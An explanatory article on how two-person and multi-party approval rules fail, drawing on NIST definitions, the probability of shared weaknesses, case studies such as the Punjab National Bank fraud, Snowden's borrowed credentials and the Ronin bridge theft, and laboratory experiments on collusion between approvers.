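# How two-person and multi-party approval rules fail in practice

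## What is a two-person rule, and what does it need in order to work?

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to carry out an action, so that neither can do it alone, whatever their rank. Armed forces apply such rules to nuclear weapons and cryptographic keys, banks apply them to payments, and AI companies have begun to apply them to the files that hold their most capable models. The rule is also called two-person integrity, dual control or dual authorization. Multi-party approval is the general case, where a set number of people, two or more, must agree before an action goes ahead.

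A two-person rule is meant to catch mistakes and to prevent deliberate misuse. People often treat these purposes as one, but a rule can serve the first well and the second badly. The nuclear historian Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, quotes a US Air Force instruction that covers both. It says the rule is meant "to make sure that a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act" or an unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon. An incorrect act may be an honest mistake, which an attentive colleague is usually enough to catch. An unauthorised one may be the work of a thief, spy or saboteur with a valid badge, so the colleague must also be someone that person cannot fool, bribe, frighten or impersonate.

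### Three examples

Launching a Minuteman, an American nuclear missile kept in an underground silo, required two officers in a separate control centre. When they received a coded launch order, they had to agree that it was authentic (National Park Service) before they opened the box that held the two launch keys. Each officer took one key, and they turned the keys in unison. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one officer could not turn both (National Park Service, *Countdown to Doomsday*). The launch also needed a second "vote" from another control centre or an airborne command post. The two-person rule applied only to carrying out a launch order, and the President alone could decide to give one.

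Under a two-person rule for company bank payments, one employee enters the payment and a colleague checks and approves it. Banks call them the maker and the checker. On the online platform of the American bank Citi, the checker must log in with the same level of authentication as the maker, and a customer can require up to nine levels of approval for large or sensitive transactions.

The third example is access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second party's authorisation. The access expires after a limited time.

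The second person does something different in each case. The missile officers act together, in the same room and at the same time. The checker acts after the maker, perhaps from another city, but approves a specific payment. The second party at an AI company approves a period of access, and so has to trust the first person with what happens during that period.

### Terms

Many organisations borrow their security definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST defines *dual authorization* as a system of storage and handling that prevents individual access to a resource. At least two authorised people must be present and act, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures" in the task at hand. Under this definition, a second person who cannot tell a right procedure from a wrong one does not count, even with full authority to sign.

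NIST also uses the term more loosely. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, reproduces NIST's security control on dual authorization, which requires only "the approval of two authorized individuals". Someone who approves remotely by phone meets this control but not the glossary definition. NIST's *two-person control* entry is at the strict end and requires at least two people to keep the material under continuous surveillance. Two organisations can therefore both report that they have a two-person rule when one has two people watching each other and the other only requires two people to press an approval button.

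Split knowledge means dividing a secret so that no single holder can use or reconstruct it. A crude way to do this is to give each of two people half of a six-digit safe combination. Neither can open the safe immediately, but each has only a thousand combinations left to try, while an outsider has a million. Under the stricter definition in NIST's *split knowledge* entry, a cryptographic key is divided into n shares, k of which can rebuild it, and anyone with only k – 1 shares learns nothing about the key except possibly its length.

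A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 does this with school geometry. To let any two holders recover a secret number, it uses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each holder one point on the line, away from the axis. Two points determine the line and so reveal the secret, but a single point reveals nothing about it, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. (Real systems use arithmetic with a finite set of numbers, which makes this exactly true.) To require three holders, the method uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Some schemes avoid reassembling the key by having each holder use a share to do part of the cryptographic work. This is safer because a thief could steal a reassembled key from a single machine.

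The quorum is the number of people who must take part out of all those entitled to, written m-of-n. The two officers in a launch centre are a 2-of-2 quorum. A company that lets any three of its five directors release a reserve fund has a 3-of-5 quorum, and can still release the fund when two directors are away.

Separation of duties is broader than the two-person rule. It is the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. In the example from NIST's *SoD* entry, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. An organisation can enforce this statically, by defining roles that the same person may never hold, or dynamically, at the time of access. NIST classes the two-person rule as a dynamic form, in which any authorised user may act first and any *different* authorised user may act second. Two engineers with the same job and privileges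 can therefore satisfy a two-person rule even though their duties are not separated.

Separation of duties also covers cases that a two-person rule does not. For example, the NIST text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* says that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records. It says this reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". Two-person rules have the same limit, because two people who have agreed to steal something can still satisfy the rule.

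### One request from start to finish

Suppose a clerk at a manufacturer has to wire $400,000 to a supplier that has recently changed its bank account. The *request* is the payee, account number and amount that the clerk enters. It may be false before any colleague sees it, if a fraudster sent the notice of the new account and the clerk believed it. If the company requires a second approval only for payments above $100,000, a dishonest clerk can avoid the check by splitting the $400,000 into five payments of $80,000.

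The request also needs a *justification* that the checker can test, such as an invoice number and a contract rather than just "supplier payment". If the system requires a reason but accepts any text, people will enter many reasons that are too vague to check.

The *identity check* is meant to confirm that the maker and the checker are who they appear to be, but it only confirms that someone holds a password, a phone or a security key. If the clerk knows the checker's password, or a thief has tricked the checker into confirming a login, one person can do both steps and the bank will record two people.

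The rule exists for the *review* stage. A good checker compares the request with information the maker did not supply, for instance by calling the supplier on a number already on file. The FDIC, which insures and examines many American banks, lists callback requirements among its wire-transfer controls, along with separate staff for originating, receiving and approving transfers. A checker who reads only the maker's attachment will repeat any error in it. A busy checker may not read even that, and one whose computer is controlled by an attacker may read carefully and still see the wrong account number.

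At *approval*, the checker records a judgement as a yes or no. Pressure can affect that answer. The finance director may be waiting, the supplier may have threatened to stop deliveries, or the checker may report to the maker. A refusal may also achieve little if the clerk can send the same payment to someone more obliging.

*Execution* can differ from what the checker approved. If the clerk can still edit the account number after approval, the money could go to an account the checker never approved. When approval grants temporary access, as with model weights, the person given access may do the stated job and then something else. Keeping the access period short limits this but doesn't prevent it.

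The *log* should show who asked, who approved, and what happened next. The FDIC's list includes a wire log, record retention and exception reporting. Logs fail when staff share accounts, when an administrator can alter the entries, or when nobody reads them. Even a perfect log is useful only after the fact, when it may help to recover the $400,000 or at least establish who sent it.

### The conditions

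A second approval adds protection only if the approvers are separate people who understand what they are approving, are free to refuse it, see the true request, and control the only route to the asset. If even one of these five conditions is unmet, the rule may give no protection against an attacker who exploits that weakness.

A two-person rule needs two people, and separate accounts don't guarantee that. Citi highly recommends dual approval for payments but requires it for changes to user profiles and entitlements. That priority is sensible, because an employee who could create users alone could set up a second approver's account and then give both approvals for every payment.

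NIST's glossary definition requires both people to understand the act they are approving, which becomes harder as the act becomes more technical. Most adults can judge whether a payee looks right, but far fewer can tell whether a script that reads model weights also sends them somewhere. Those who can are likely to be on the same small team as the script's author.

Even under the strictest rules, the freedom to refuse is limited. The Minuteman crew could judge that an order was not authentic, but had no part in deciding whether a launch was wise. Urgency limits this freedom further. In its control text, NIST tells organisations to weigh the risk of dual authorization when public safety requires an immediate response. Organisations usually handle this with break-glass access, an emergency route that bypasses normal approval and is supposed to leave a record for later review. Every such route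 is an exception to the last condition.

The last condition, that the two-person process be the only route, is tedious to achieve. Two locks on a vault's front door are practically useless if the vault also has a back door. Computer systems have many back doors that exist for legitimate reasons, such as backups, administrator accounts, maintenance tools and old copies on test machines. When Anthropic described its approval system, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do. Most large organisations probably have the same work left.

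Of the conditions a two-person rule needs, approvers can do least on their own to ensure that they see the true request, because they normally depend on a screen to learn what they are signing. If the maker and the checker use the same compromised software, both can sign the wrong request even when they are careful and honest.

### The arithmetic

Suppose an attacker can subvert any one approver with probability p, by whatever means, and that subverting one doesn't make subverting the other more likely. The attacker then subverts both with probability p². If p is 0.05, adding a second approver takes one more person's time and cuts the risk from 5% to 0.25%, a twentyfold reduction.

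The independence is doing all the work. Now add a common-cause failure, one event that defeats both approvers at once, such as a shared password or a compromised display, and let its probability be c. Either that event happens, or it does not and the attacker has to subvert each approver separately. The total risk is

c + (1 – c)p².

With c = 0.01 this comes to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025, or about 1.25%. That is five times the 0.25% risk when c is zero, and c accounts for four fifths of the total. Both inputs are illustrative, since nobody has good measurements of them, but in this example reducing c would lower the risk most.

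| Arrangement | Risk that a bad action goes through |
|---|---|
| Two approvers, fully independent, p = 5% | 0.25% |
| Two approvers, p = 5%, c = 1% | 1.25% |
| The same with p halved to 2.5% | 1.06% |
| The same with a third approver | 1.01% |
| Two approvers, p = 5%, c halved to 0.5% | 0.75% |

Adding approvers cannot bring the risk below c, the risk from weaknesses they share. Halving c reduces the total risk more than halving every approver's individual weakness or adding a third person. Shared weaknesses matter more than individual ones once c exceeds roughly p², which is 1 in 400 here.

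The formula still understates the risk in many real arrangements, because it treats approvers as either wholly independent or defeated together. Often the second approver relies on the first. If a checker assumes that a trusted maker has looked, and so passes half of the bad requests the maker sends, the risk is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. That is ten times p², even with no shared password or compromised screen.

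Extra people can even make security worse. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at American nuclear facilities, the popular remedy after the attacks of September 2001, might have this effect. He gave three mechanisms: an added guard can be the insider who defeats the whole system (common-mode error), each guard may do less because others are there (social shirking), and managers who feel protected may take more risks (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a generic security system and found support for two of the three, though a simulation can't show how often these mechanisms operate in practice.

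An extra guard is one more person with access, whereas an extra required approver is one more person the attacker must win over. Hiring guards is closer to enlarging the pool of people who can approve a request without changing the number of approvals required. A requester who can choose among twenty colleagues needs to find only the most careless one.

### Why the published cases mislead

It would be better to measure these probabilities than to assume them, but the public record is a poor source because it mostly records failures. When a two-person rule fails and money disappears, there are court papers, regulators' findings and newspaper stories. A checker who rejects a suspicious payment may leave only a line in an internal log, and there is no record of a dishonest employee who gives up on a theft because it would need a colleague's help.

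Suppose one two-person rule stops 97 of 100 attempts and another stops three of six. Each rule fails three times. If those failures all become public and nothing else does, an outsider can't tell which rule worked better.

The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because some failures never come to light. Theft of information is especially hard to notice, since copying a secret leaves the original in place. Organisations with classified work or nervous customers also have reason to keep quiet about the failures they do find. Wellerstein's reference entry on the nuclear rule, last updated in 2018, lists "known violations of the two-man rule" among the things to be added.

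Case histories are good evidence of how approval rules fail, often in close detail, and the same kind of failure can happen again. Measuring how often the rules fail requires counting all attempts to get around them, including the unsuccessful ones. Controlled experiments provide that count, as do seeded requests, which are deliberately bad requests that an organisation inserts to test whether its approvers refuse them.

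## How do two approvals turn into one?

Approval software checks credentials rather than people, so anyone who holds two approvers' credentials can satisfy a two-person rule alone, without colluding with anyone. This can happen in mundane ways: colleagues share passwords or lend each other login tokens, an employee has two accounts, an administrator adds a name to the list of approvers, or a permission meant for one busy month stays in force for years. An outsider can also obtain credentials by tricking an approver out of a login or by taking over the system that manages both approvers' computers.

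### Shared passwords at Punjab National Bank

In February 2018 Punjab National Bank (PNB), one of India's largest state-owned banks, disclosed a fraud of about $1.8 billion that had run at a single Mumbai branch from 2011 to 2017. The case is still in the courts. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nirav Modi Aide Denied Bail In PNB Fraud Case* (2026), a judge refused bail in October to an associate of Nirav Modi, the celebrity jeweller at the centre of the case, partly because the associate might not appear for trial. Modi, his uncle Mehul Choksi, and Gokulnath Shetty, the deputy manager whom the bank accuses of issuing the fraudulent guarantees, have all denied wrongdoing. Nearly everything public about the method comes from the bank and the police.

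The guarantees were letters of undertaking. *The Punjab National Bank Fraud in India* (Narayan, 2018) explains how they work. A jeweller who imports diamonds has to pay suppliers in foreign currency. The jeweller's bank sends a letter of undertaking to another bank's foreign branch, which then gives the jeweller a short-term loan. If the jeweller doesn't repay it, the bank that sent the letter must. That bank normally takes a cash deposit as protection, usually for the full amount. Modi's firms had no credit limit for these letters and put down no deposit. Central bank guidelines capped such credit at 90 days, but the firms rolled the loans over repeatedly.

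PNB sent the letters over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to instruct and guarantee one another. One person was supposed to enter each message and another to approve it, an arrangement known as maker and checker. In a report carried by the Daily Times in February 2018, Reuters, citing court documents and bank executives, said Shetty had passwords that let him do both, and that in at least some instances a more junior official could too. The Indian news site ThePrint described two passwords that the deputy manager and his clerk shared. The overseas bank received a genuine PNB message and couldn't tell how many people had entered and approved it.

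It is unclear how much the junior official knew. His uncle told Reuters that the official had followed his superiors' orders without understanding what he was doing. If that is right, the second approval consisted only of entering a password. If he did understand, the case is closer to collusion. Prosecutors allege a wide conspiracy in any event. Joshi reported in July 2026, in *CBI Chargesheets Former Auditor, 3 Gitanjali Gems Executives*, that a court had found a prima facie case against the branch's former chief internal auditor.

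A second control should have caught the letters even when one person held both passwords. The bank was supposed to record every guarantee in its core ledger as money it might owe. But PNB had not connected SWIFT to the ledger, so staff had to re-enter each transaction by hand. If an official skipped this step, the guarantee still bound the bank but did not appear in its books.

PNB's own investigators wrote a 162-page report on how this lasted seven years. Reuters described it in The Quint's *Multiple Level Lapse in PNB Led to Banking Scam*. The international banking and IT departments had put off connecting the two systems. Internal rules also required the branch to compare its SWIFT log with the ledger every day, and the investigators thought this check alone "would have nailed the whole act at the incipient stage". The regional office received only two of the branch's twelve monthly reconciliation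 reports in 2017 but still certified that the branch complied. Inspectors visited ten times between 2010 and 2017 and reported no problems.

The central bank asked about SWIFT in 2016. According to the International Chamber of Commerce, police allege that PNB executives misled the central bank by replying that staff sent outgoing messages only after making the ledger entries. Lotlikar reported in September 2026, in *NCLT Removes Former PNB Executive Director Sanjiv Sharan*, that a company tribunal found no material showing that one of those executives was complicit in the fraud, though the tribunal left room for further evidence.

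Shetty also had broader permissions than his rank allowed. An official at his level could approve transactions of up to 2.5 million rupees, about $37,000, without a senior colleague, but somebody had given him unlimited powers. The investigators did not explain how. They counted more than 1,200 fraudulent guarantees. PNB policy was to move officers after three years in one office, but Shetty stayed for seven, despite three transfer orders.

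Shetty retired in May 2017. The following January, Modi's firms asked the branch for more credit, and officials told them to deposit the full amount in cash. The firms replied that they had never had to do so before, which led the officials to check the earlier approvals. Ten inspections had missed the fraud, but the bank discovered it eight months after Shetty left. If the bank had transferred him on schedule in 2013, it would probably have found out years earlier.

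A senior PNB executive told Reuters that password sharing was not best practice but happened in busy branches. With a crowd of customers in the morning, he said, "you look for shortcuts", and employees do one another's work. A two-person rule needs two people to be free at the same time. When one of them is at the counter, a shared password keeps the queue moving, and on almost every day it does no harm. But a dishonest manager may have had both passwords for years before he decides to misuse them.

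Reuters reported in The Quint's *PNB Adopts Strict SWIFT Controls After Nirav Modi Fraud Case* that PNB changed its procedures within days of the disclosure. Each SWIFT message now needed three different officers to create, verify and authorise it, instead of two people. Clerks could no longer start messages, and officers' limits depended on their rank. A new unit in Mumbai would check most branch messages against the core ledger before re-authorising them, and would keep its rejections on record for the auditors.

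Adding a third officer is the weakest of these changes. Staff who share two passwords to save time can share three, and needing more people gives them more reason to share. The central unit is much better, because its staff work outside the branch and compare the message with a separate record. They reject the message if an official has left the guarantee out of the ledger, and if it is in the ledger, others can see it.

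### Borrowed credentials at the NSA

Passwords are easy to share because two people can know the same one. Hardware-bound credentials are harder to share because the secret key never leaves a physical token or a computer's security chip. One person then needs two tokens to give two approvals. But a colleague can still lend a token or log in on someone else's behalf, and there is a well-documented case at the US National Security Agency (NSA).

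Edward Snowden, a contractor and systems administrator for the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's classified documents in 2013. *Congressional Notification* (Bauman, 2014), an NSA memo to the House Judiciary Committee, reported that a civilian employee had admitted to the FBI that he let Snowden use his digital certificate, which identified him to the agency's classified network, to reach material he knew Snowden was not allowed to see. At Snowden's request, the employee also typed the certificate's password at Snowden's computer. Snowden captured the password without the employee's knowledge, which gave him still more access. The employee did not know that Snowden planned to disclose anything. He lost his clearance and resigned in January 2014.

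That much is reasonably well established, though the admission is public only in the NSA's words. The number of other colleagues involved is disputed. Reuters reported in November 2013, citing an unnamed source, that Snowden might have persuaded 20 to 25 co-workers in Hawaii to give him their logins. According to ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014), Snowden denied stealing passwords or tricking colleagues and called the Reuters report "simply wrong". He said this a few weeks before the date of Bauman's memo. The memo also implicated a member of the military and another contractor, who both lost their access, but it did not describe what either had done.

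The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that Snowden had asked "several" co-workers for their credentials. Its footnote cites an NSA briefing, so the finding is not independent confirmation. Writing at The Century Foundation, Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received documents from Snowden, called the committee's public summary one-sided and contemptuous of fact.

Accounts also differ on whether the borrowed credentials mattered much. Venafi's *Exceeding Authorized Access*, a security company's reading of Snowden's memoir, argues that he didn't need anyone else's. He had official approval for a system that gathered documents from many intelligence sites. In the memoir, according to Venafi, the certificates and keys were stored on physical tokens that doubled as identity badges. This fits with a colleague logging in at Snowden's desk, but makes it harder to see what a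 captured password could do without the badge, which Bauman did not explain.

In the only case that anyone has admitted, the owner of the credential typed in the password himself because a systems administrator asked him to, and he presumably saw nothing sinister in it. The security company Sophos argued afterwards that requiring two login factors would have forced each credential's owner to take part, but this owner took part without that requirement. If the NSA had also required his approval as a second person, he might well have given it.

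Hardware tokens prevent copying much better than they prevent lending. A token that works only with its owner's fingerprint is harder to lend, but the owner can touch it and walk away. Staffing has to be part of the remedy. If a bank always has a spare checker on duty and a quick official way to appoint a substitute, its employees have less reason to leave two tokens in the same drawer.

### A leftover permission at the Ronin bridge

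Cryptocurrency companies often spread control over more keys than a bank would. The company Sky Mavis built a blockchain network called Ronin for its online game, *Axie Infinity*. Players moved money in and out of Ronin through a bridge, which held their deposits until withdrawal. Fortune (2022) reported that any withdrawal needed signatures from five of the bridge's nine validators, which were computers that each had a signing key.

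On 23 March 2022 an attacker obtained five signatures and used them to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital dollar, in two transactions. The stolen funds were worth more than $600 million. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

According to *Back to Building*, Ronin's postmortem, the attacker compromised one Sky Mavis employee with a targeted phishing message, then moved through the company's systems to its validators. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, one short of the quorum of five.

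The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's community that ran another validator. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and wanted to process some of their transactions for free. It asked the DAO for help, and the DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Three months later the attacker, who already had access to Sky Mavis's systems, used the server that handled the free transactions to get the DAO's signature.

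Five-of-nine sounds like five separate break-ins, but the number depends on who controls the keys.

| Control of the nine keys | Organisations an attacker must break into |
|---|---|
| Nine separate operators | 5 |
| Sky Mavis runs four, separate operators run the rest | 2 |
| Sky Mavis runs four and can also sign for the Axie DAO | 1 |

Sky Mavis presumably thought it was in the second row. It had been in the third since November.

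Sky Mavis didn't notice the theft for six days because it had no proper system for tracking large outflows. The signatures were valid and the bridge worked as designed. No one had to review withdrawals, however large. Sky Mavis said the rebuilt bridge would require human involvement for withdrawals that large.

It also added validators, with a target of 21 within three months and more than 100 eventually. This helps only if other organisations run them. If withdrawals needed 11 of 21 signatures and one company held 11 of the keys, a single break-in would still be enough to approve a withdrawal. A more useful figure than the number of validators is the smallest number of independent organisations, or of independent people within one organisation, whose keys and delegated permissions add up to a quorum.

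An expiry date would have been an easy fix. If the DAO's permission had expired at the end of 2021 unless somebody renewed it, the attacker would have had only four signatures. An expiry date would also protect a bank where the checker delegates approvals to the maker during a holiday and forgets to take them back. But a delegation that expires at a bad moment stops legitimate work, and people who have been through that tend to choose a date far in the future.

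### Second accounts and the list of approvers

Most approval software stops users from approving their own requests, but it normally does so by checking whether the two accounts are the same, and one person may have several accounts. Many organisations give administrators one account for email and a more powerful one for maintenance, to limit the damage a malicious attachment can do. If both accounts can approve requests, an administrator can make a request from one and approve it from the other. The same problem arises when the person making a request controls an automated account that can approve it.

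To ban self-approval properly, an organisation has to link every account to a person, usually through the staff records, and make the software compare people rather than accounts. The ban then depends on the accuracy of those records, and a contractor who returns through a different agency may appear in them as two people. Automated accounts often belong to a team, so the software may have to reject them as approvers. The ban also doesn't stop someone from approving their own request through a colleague's account, because that account is linked to a different person.

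Administrators can get around the second approval more directly. Someone who can edit the list of approvers can add an account they control, approve the request, and remove the account. Someone who can reset passwords can log in as an existing approver, and someone who can change the policy can lower the quorum from two to one for five minutes. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book on secure systems, Barrett, Joyner, Ward and colleagues describe Google's practice and expect the authorization policy to become one of the most security-sensitive pieces of configuration an organisation has.

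The remedy is to require multi-party approval for changes to the approval system, as Citi does for user profiles. Google announced a version for customers of Workspace, its office software, in April 2024. IT Brew (2024) reported that a second administrator would have to approve certain sensitive actions, such as turning off multi-factor authentication. The feature is for customers with more than one "super admin" account, so a customer whose only administrator has two such accounts would seem to qualify, which brings back the problem of linked accounts.

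For this to work, the protected actions must include every change that could produce a second approval: creating accounts, resetting passwords, registering new tokens, editing roles, and switching the protection off. If one is missing, an administrator can use it to get around the others. The approval software also runs on servers and keeps its rules in a database, and whoever administers those may be able to change the rules without opening the software. An organisation can put a two-person rule on the servers as well, but at some level it has to rely on a small group of trusted people and on logs that this group cannot alter.

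### Approvers whose devices share a manager

Two approvers can depend on a single system even if each has their own account and token and no administrator can impersonate them. Companies typically manage all their employees' computers centrally, using software that can install programs on any of them. An intruder who controls that software can wait for each approver to log in, then send an approval from each machine. Barrett and colleagues identify this as the key weakness of multi-party approval in large organisations, and add that an attacker who can compromise one workstation can more easily compromise many when they are all alike.

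A classic defence is to give each user in a sensitive role two computers, one for email and the web and a more trusted one for critical work. Barrett and colleagues found this expensive and hard to maintain. Users wanted mostly the same features on both machines, and maintenance suffered once managers turned to other concerns.

They describe requiring approval from a locked-down phone instead, for certain very risky operations. An engineer sends the command from a managed desktop computer. The receiving service does not act until it has a cryptographically signed approval from a separate approval service, which sends the request to the engineer's phone and signs only after the engineer accepts it there. An intruder who controls every desktop in the company can still send commands but cannot confirm them. Phones are also easier to harden than desktops, because people accept tighter limits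 on which apps they can install and what the phone can connect to.

Google calls this three-factor authorization. The same person makes the request and confirms it on the phone, so it is not a two-person rule, though it can easily be mistaken for one. Barrett and colleagues say that on its own it gives no protection against insiders, since a dishonest engineer will confirm their own dishonest command. They recommend combining it with an ordinary web-based approval from a second person. The phone confirmation then protects against compromised desktops, and the second person's approval protects against a dishonest engineer.

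The combination still fails if a dishonest engineer has taken over a colleague's desktop, because the engineer can confirm the command on their own phone and forge the colleague's web approval. Requiring the colleague to approve on a hardened phone too would close this gap but add more delay. The phones must also be managed separately from the desktops, because an intruder in a system that manages both may control both. And if a single support worker can register a replacement phone for any approver, that worker can set up the second approval alone.

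## When do approvers collude, and can they be forced?

Two people with separate accounts and tokens can still defeat a two-person rule if they agree to break it, or if somebody threatens them. Anti-corruption bodies call the rule the four-eyes principle, and a few economists have tested it in the laboratory. In one of their experiments, adding a second official almost doubled the rate of corruption. That result runs counter to the usual argument for the rule, which is that a thief needs a dishonest colleague and most colleagues are honest.

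### Bribery games

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, paid 192 participants at the University of Munich to play a bribery game. One player, the briber, had 12 units of money and could offer any part of it to an official. The experimenter tripled the offer, on the theory that money means more to a poor official than to a rich client. The official could reject the offer, or accept it and then choose whether to return the favour. Returning it cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from the public. The public's loss fell on other participants in most sessions and reduced a donation to Doctors Without Borders in the rest. The instructions used neutral language and gave no hint that the subject was corruption.

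Groups stayed together for ten rounds. Some had one official, and others had two who had to agree. The two first voted separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's vote and they voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange typed messages for a minute. The deal failed if they could not agree after that, so either official could block any deal.

Single officials completed corrupt deals 25% of the time. If two such officials decided independently, both would agree only about 6% of the time, but pairs completed 47% of deals when each official received the full bribe. When they had to split the bribe, bribers made larger offers and pairs completed 42%.

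Schikora also recorded the officials' first votes, which help to explain the increase.

| Arrangement | Deals that both officials backed at the first vote | Corrupt deals completed |
|---|---|---|
| One official | – | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 24% | 47% |
| Two officials splitting the bribe | 22% | 42% |

If a disagreement at the first vote had counted as a refusal, pairs would have been about as corrupt as single officials. Almost all the increase came after the officials had seen each other's votes. The comparison is only suggestive, because players who knew that the first vote was final might have voted differently. Even 24% is four times what independent decisions would give, because both officials saw the same offer and a generous one tempted both.

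When the officials disagreed at first, the one who wanted the deal won in 73% of cases with full bribes and 53% with split ones. Of the 132 statements that Schikora classified from their messages, more than half argued for a strategy that would bring in more money, for example "Let us cooperate, otherwise we won't get any profit". About one in eight mentioned the harm to others, but most of those also mentioned profit, and only about five appealed to the harm alone. Four of those five came before a deal that failed, so objecting only to the harm may be effective, but five statements are far too few to tell.

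Pairs also seem to have been more likely than single officials to refuse small bribes in order to get the briber to pay more. Schikora estimated that, for a bribe of 2 units, pairs would complete 9% of deals and single officials 15%. For a bribe of 10 units, pairs would complete 92% and single officials 72%. An employer who tested such a pair with a small bribe would have wrongly concluded that they were unusually honest.

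These results suggest that approvers should record their decisions before they see each other's, and that a disagreement should go to a third person instead of back to the same two. This makes honest checking harder, because a checker often learns what is wrong with a request by talking to the person who made it. A reasonable compromise is to let approvers ask questions in writing, where others can read them, and to keep the first vote on record.

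The experiment has limits. It counted only completed deals as corruption, which left out cases where an official took the bribe and gave nothing in return. Pairs therefore scored higher partly because they kept their side of the bargain more often. Officials could not report each other, a fixed fee stood in for the risk of getting caught, and there were only 28 pairs.

In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) found that adding a second person had no effect when people played a bribery game once, but reduced bribes when they played it repeatedly. However, they added the second person on the briber's side, so their game resembles a company that needs two signatures to pay a suspicious "consultant", whereas Schikora's resembles a ministry that needs two officials to award a licence. Both results could therefore be right, and together they count against any general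 claim that a second person reduces or increases corruption.

### Lying together

Approvers can also collude without a briber, for example by both vouching for something false. *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) studied this with dice. The first player rolls a die in private and reports a number. The second player sees that number, then does the same. If the two numbers match, each player earns that number in euros. Otherwise, neither earns anything. Honest players would match one time in six.

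The 20 pairs played 20 rounds each and reported matches 81.5% of the time, compared with 55% for people who played both roles alone. Half of the second players reported a match in every round, which an honest player would do about once in four quadrillion attempts.

Some players colluded even though they could not talk. In one pair, both players reported fours for five rounds. The first player then reported another four and the second reported a six, apparently to suggest that they aim higher. In the five pairs where the first player reported a six every time, the second player always matched it. Two approvers can similarly work up to fraud by each letting small irregularities pass, without either proposing fraud.

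Matches fell sharply, to about 42%, when the second player earned a flat €1 whatever happened. They fell by a similar amount when the first player got the flat pay instead, even though only the second player could create a match. But 42% is still more than twice the rate honest reporting would produce, and the second player gained nothing by lying in the first version. Some people will help a partner cheat as a favour, much as an NSA employee lent Edward Snowden his certificate.

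Weisel and Shalvi got similar results in Britain, but later and much larger studies did not find that a partner makes people less honest. In *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2023) reported seven preregistered online studies with 7,566 people in Britain, Mexico and the United States. The odds ratio for the effect of commitment to another person was 1.08, where 1 means no effect, with a plausible range from 0.97 to 1.20. The German dice results give an odds ratio of about 3.6, and Schikora's about 2.7. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large. An earlier meta-analysis of 215 studies had found a small effect, along with signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

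Two proposed explanations for joint dishonesty are that sharing a decision dilutes each person's sense of responsibility, and that people find a lie easier to justify when it helps somebody else. If either effect were strong and general, it should have appeared in the larger studies, although those studies created only a weak bond between strangers online. The large effects come from games in which the same partners played together for ten or twenty rounds, could learn to trust each other, and earned more by cheating together. Many approvers work under similar conditions. They see the same colleagues every day, and their team may have a shared target.

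### From students to staff

Schikora's participants earned about €14 on average and risked nothing, whereas a vetted employee who helps a thief may lose a career or go to prison. That should make employees much more cautious. But a dishonest employee can spend years learning which colleagues are short of money or angry with the company, then choose whom to approach, whereas the games assigned partners at random. Laboratory rates of corruption are therefore a poor guide to how often employees collude, though the games are more useful for showing which conditions make collusion easier.

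Collusion is common among the frauds that come to light. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey of fraud examiners by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases they investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. One person acted alone in 51% of them, with a median loss of $55,000. Two people took part in 18%, with a median loss of $125,000, and three or more in 31%, with a median loss of $324,000.

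Many of the accomplices in these cases were outsiders, so collusion probably defeated a two-person rule in fewer than half of the frauds. When ACFE asked who else had taken part, 48% of the answers were other employees, 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. An employee who takes kickbacks from a vendor has an accomplice but may never have needed a colleague's approval. If the answers translate directly into cases, employees colluded with one another in about a quarter of all the frauds.

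The losses are also hard to interpret. Groups may steal more because they can get around controls, as ACFE suggests, but larger thefts may also need more people or be worth sharing with more people. If two thieves split the median loss for a pair evenly, each gets $62,500, barely more than a thief who works alone. Like other records of failure, the survey leaves out the thefts that a second signature prevented.

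Hiring carefully doesn't remove the problem, since 88% of the perpetrators had no known fraud charge or conviction.

### Making collusion harder

No court will enforce a corrupt agreement, so each side has to trust the other, and trust usually takes time to build. German federal agencies regularly rotate staff to limit that time. Abbink, in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, tested the idea in a bribery game by comparing fixed pairs of bribers and officials with pairs that changed at random every round. Rotation significantly reduced both the bribes and the harmful decisions they led to.

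That experiment rotated officials away from bribers. It did not test rotating approvers away from one another, but this could plausibly help as much, because Schikora's pairs also stayed together for all ten rounds. In ACFE's survey, only 27% of the victim organisations had a policy of job rotation or mandatory holidays. Those that did had a median loss of $65,000, against $128,000 for the others, and caught frauds in 8 months instead of 12. Organisations that rotate staff probably have other good controls too, so rotation may not explain the whole difference.

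Rotation also lets a newcomer see the old files, as happened at Punjab National Bank after the deputy manager retired. A holiday has some of the same effect if somebody else actually does the job in the meantime. In the ACFE cases, refusing to take holidays was among the warning signs associated with the largest losses and the longest frauds. The drawback of rotation is that a checker who moves every year may never learn what a normal request looks like.

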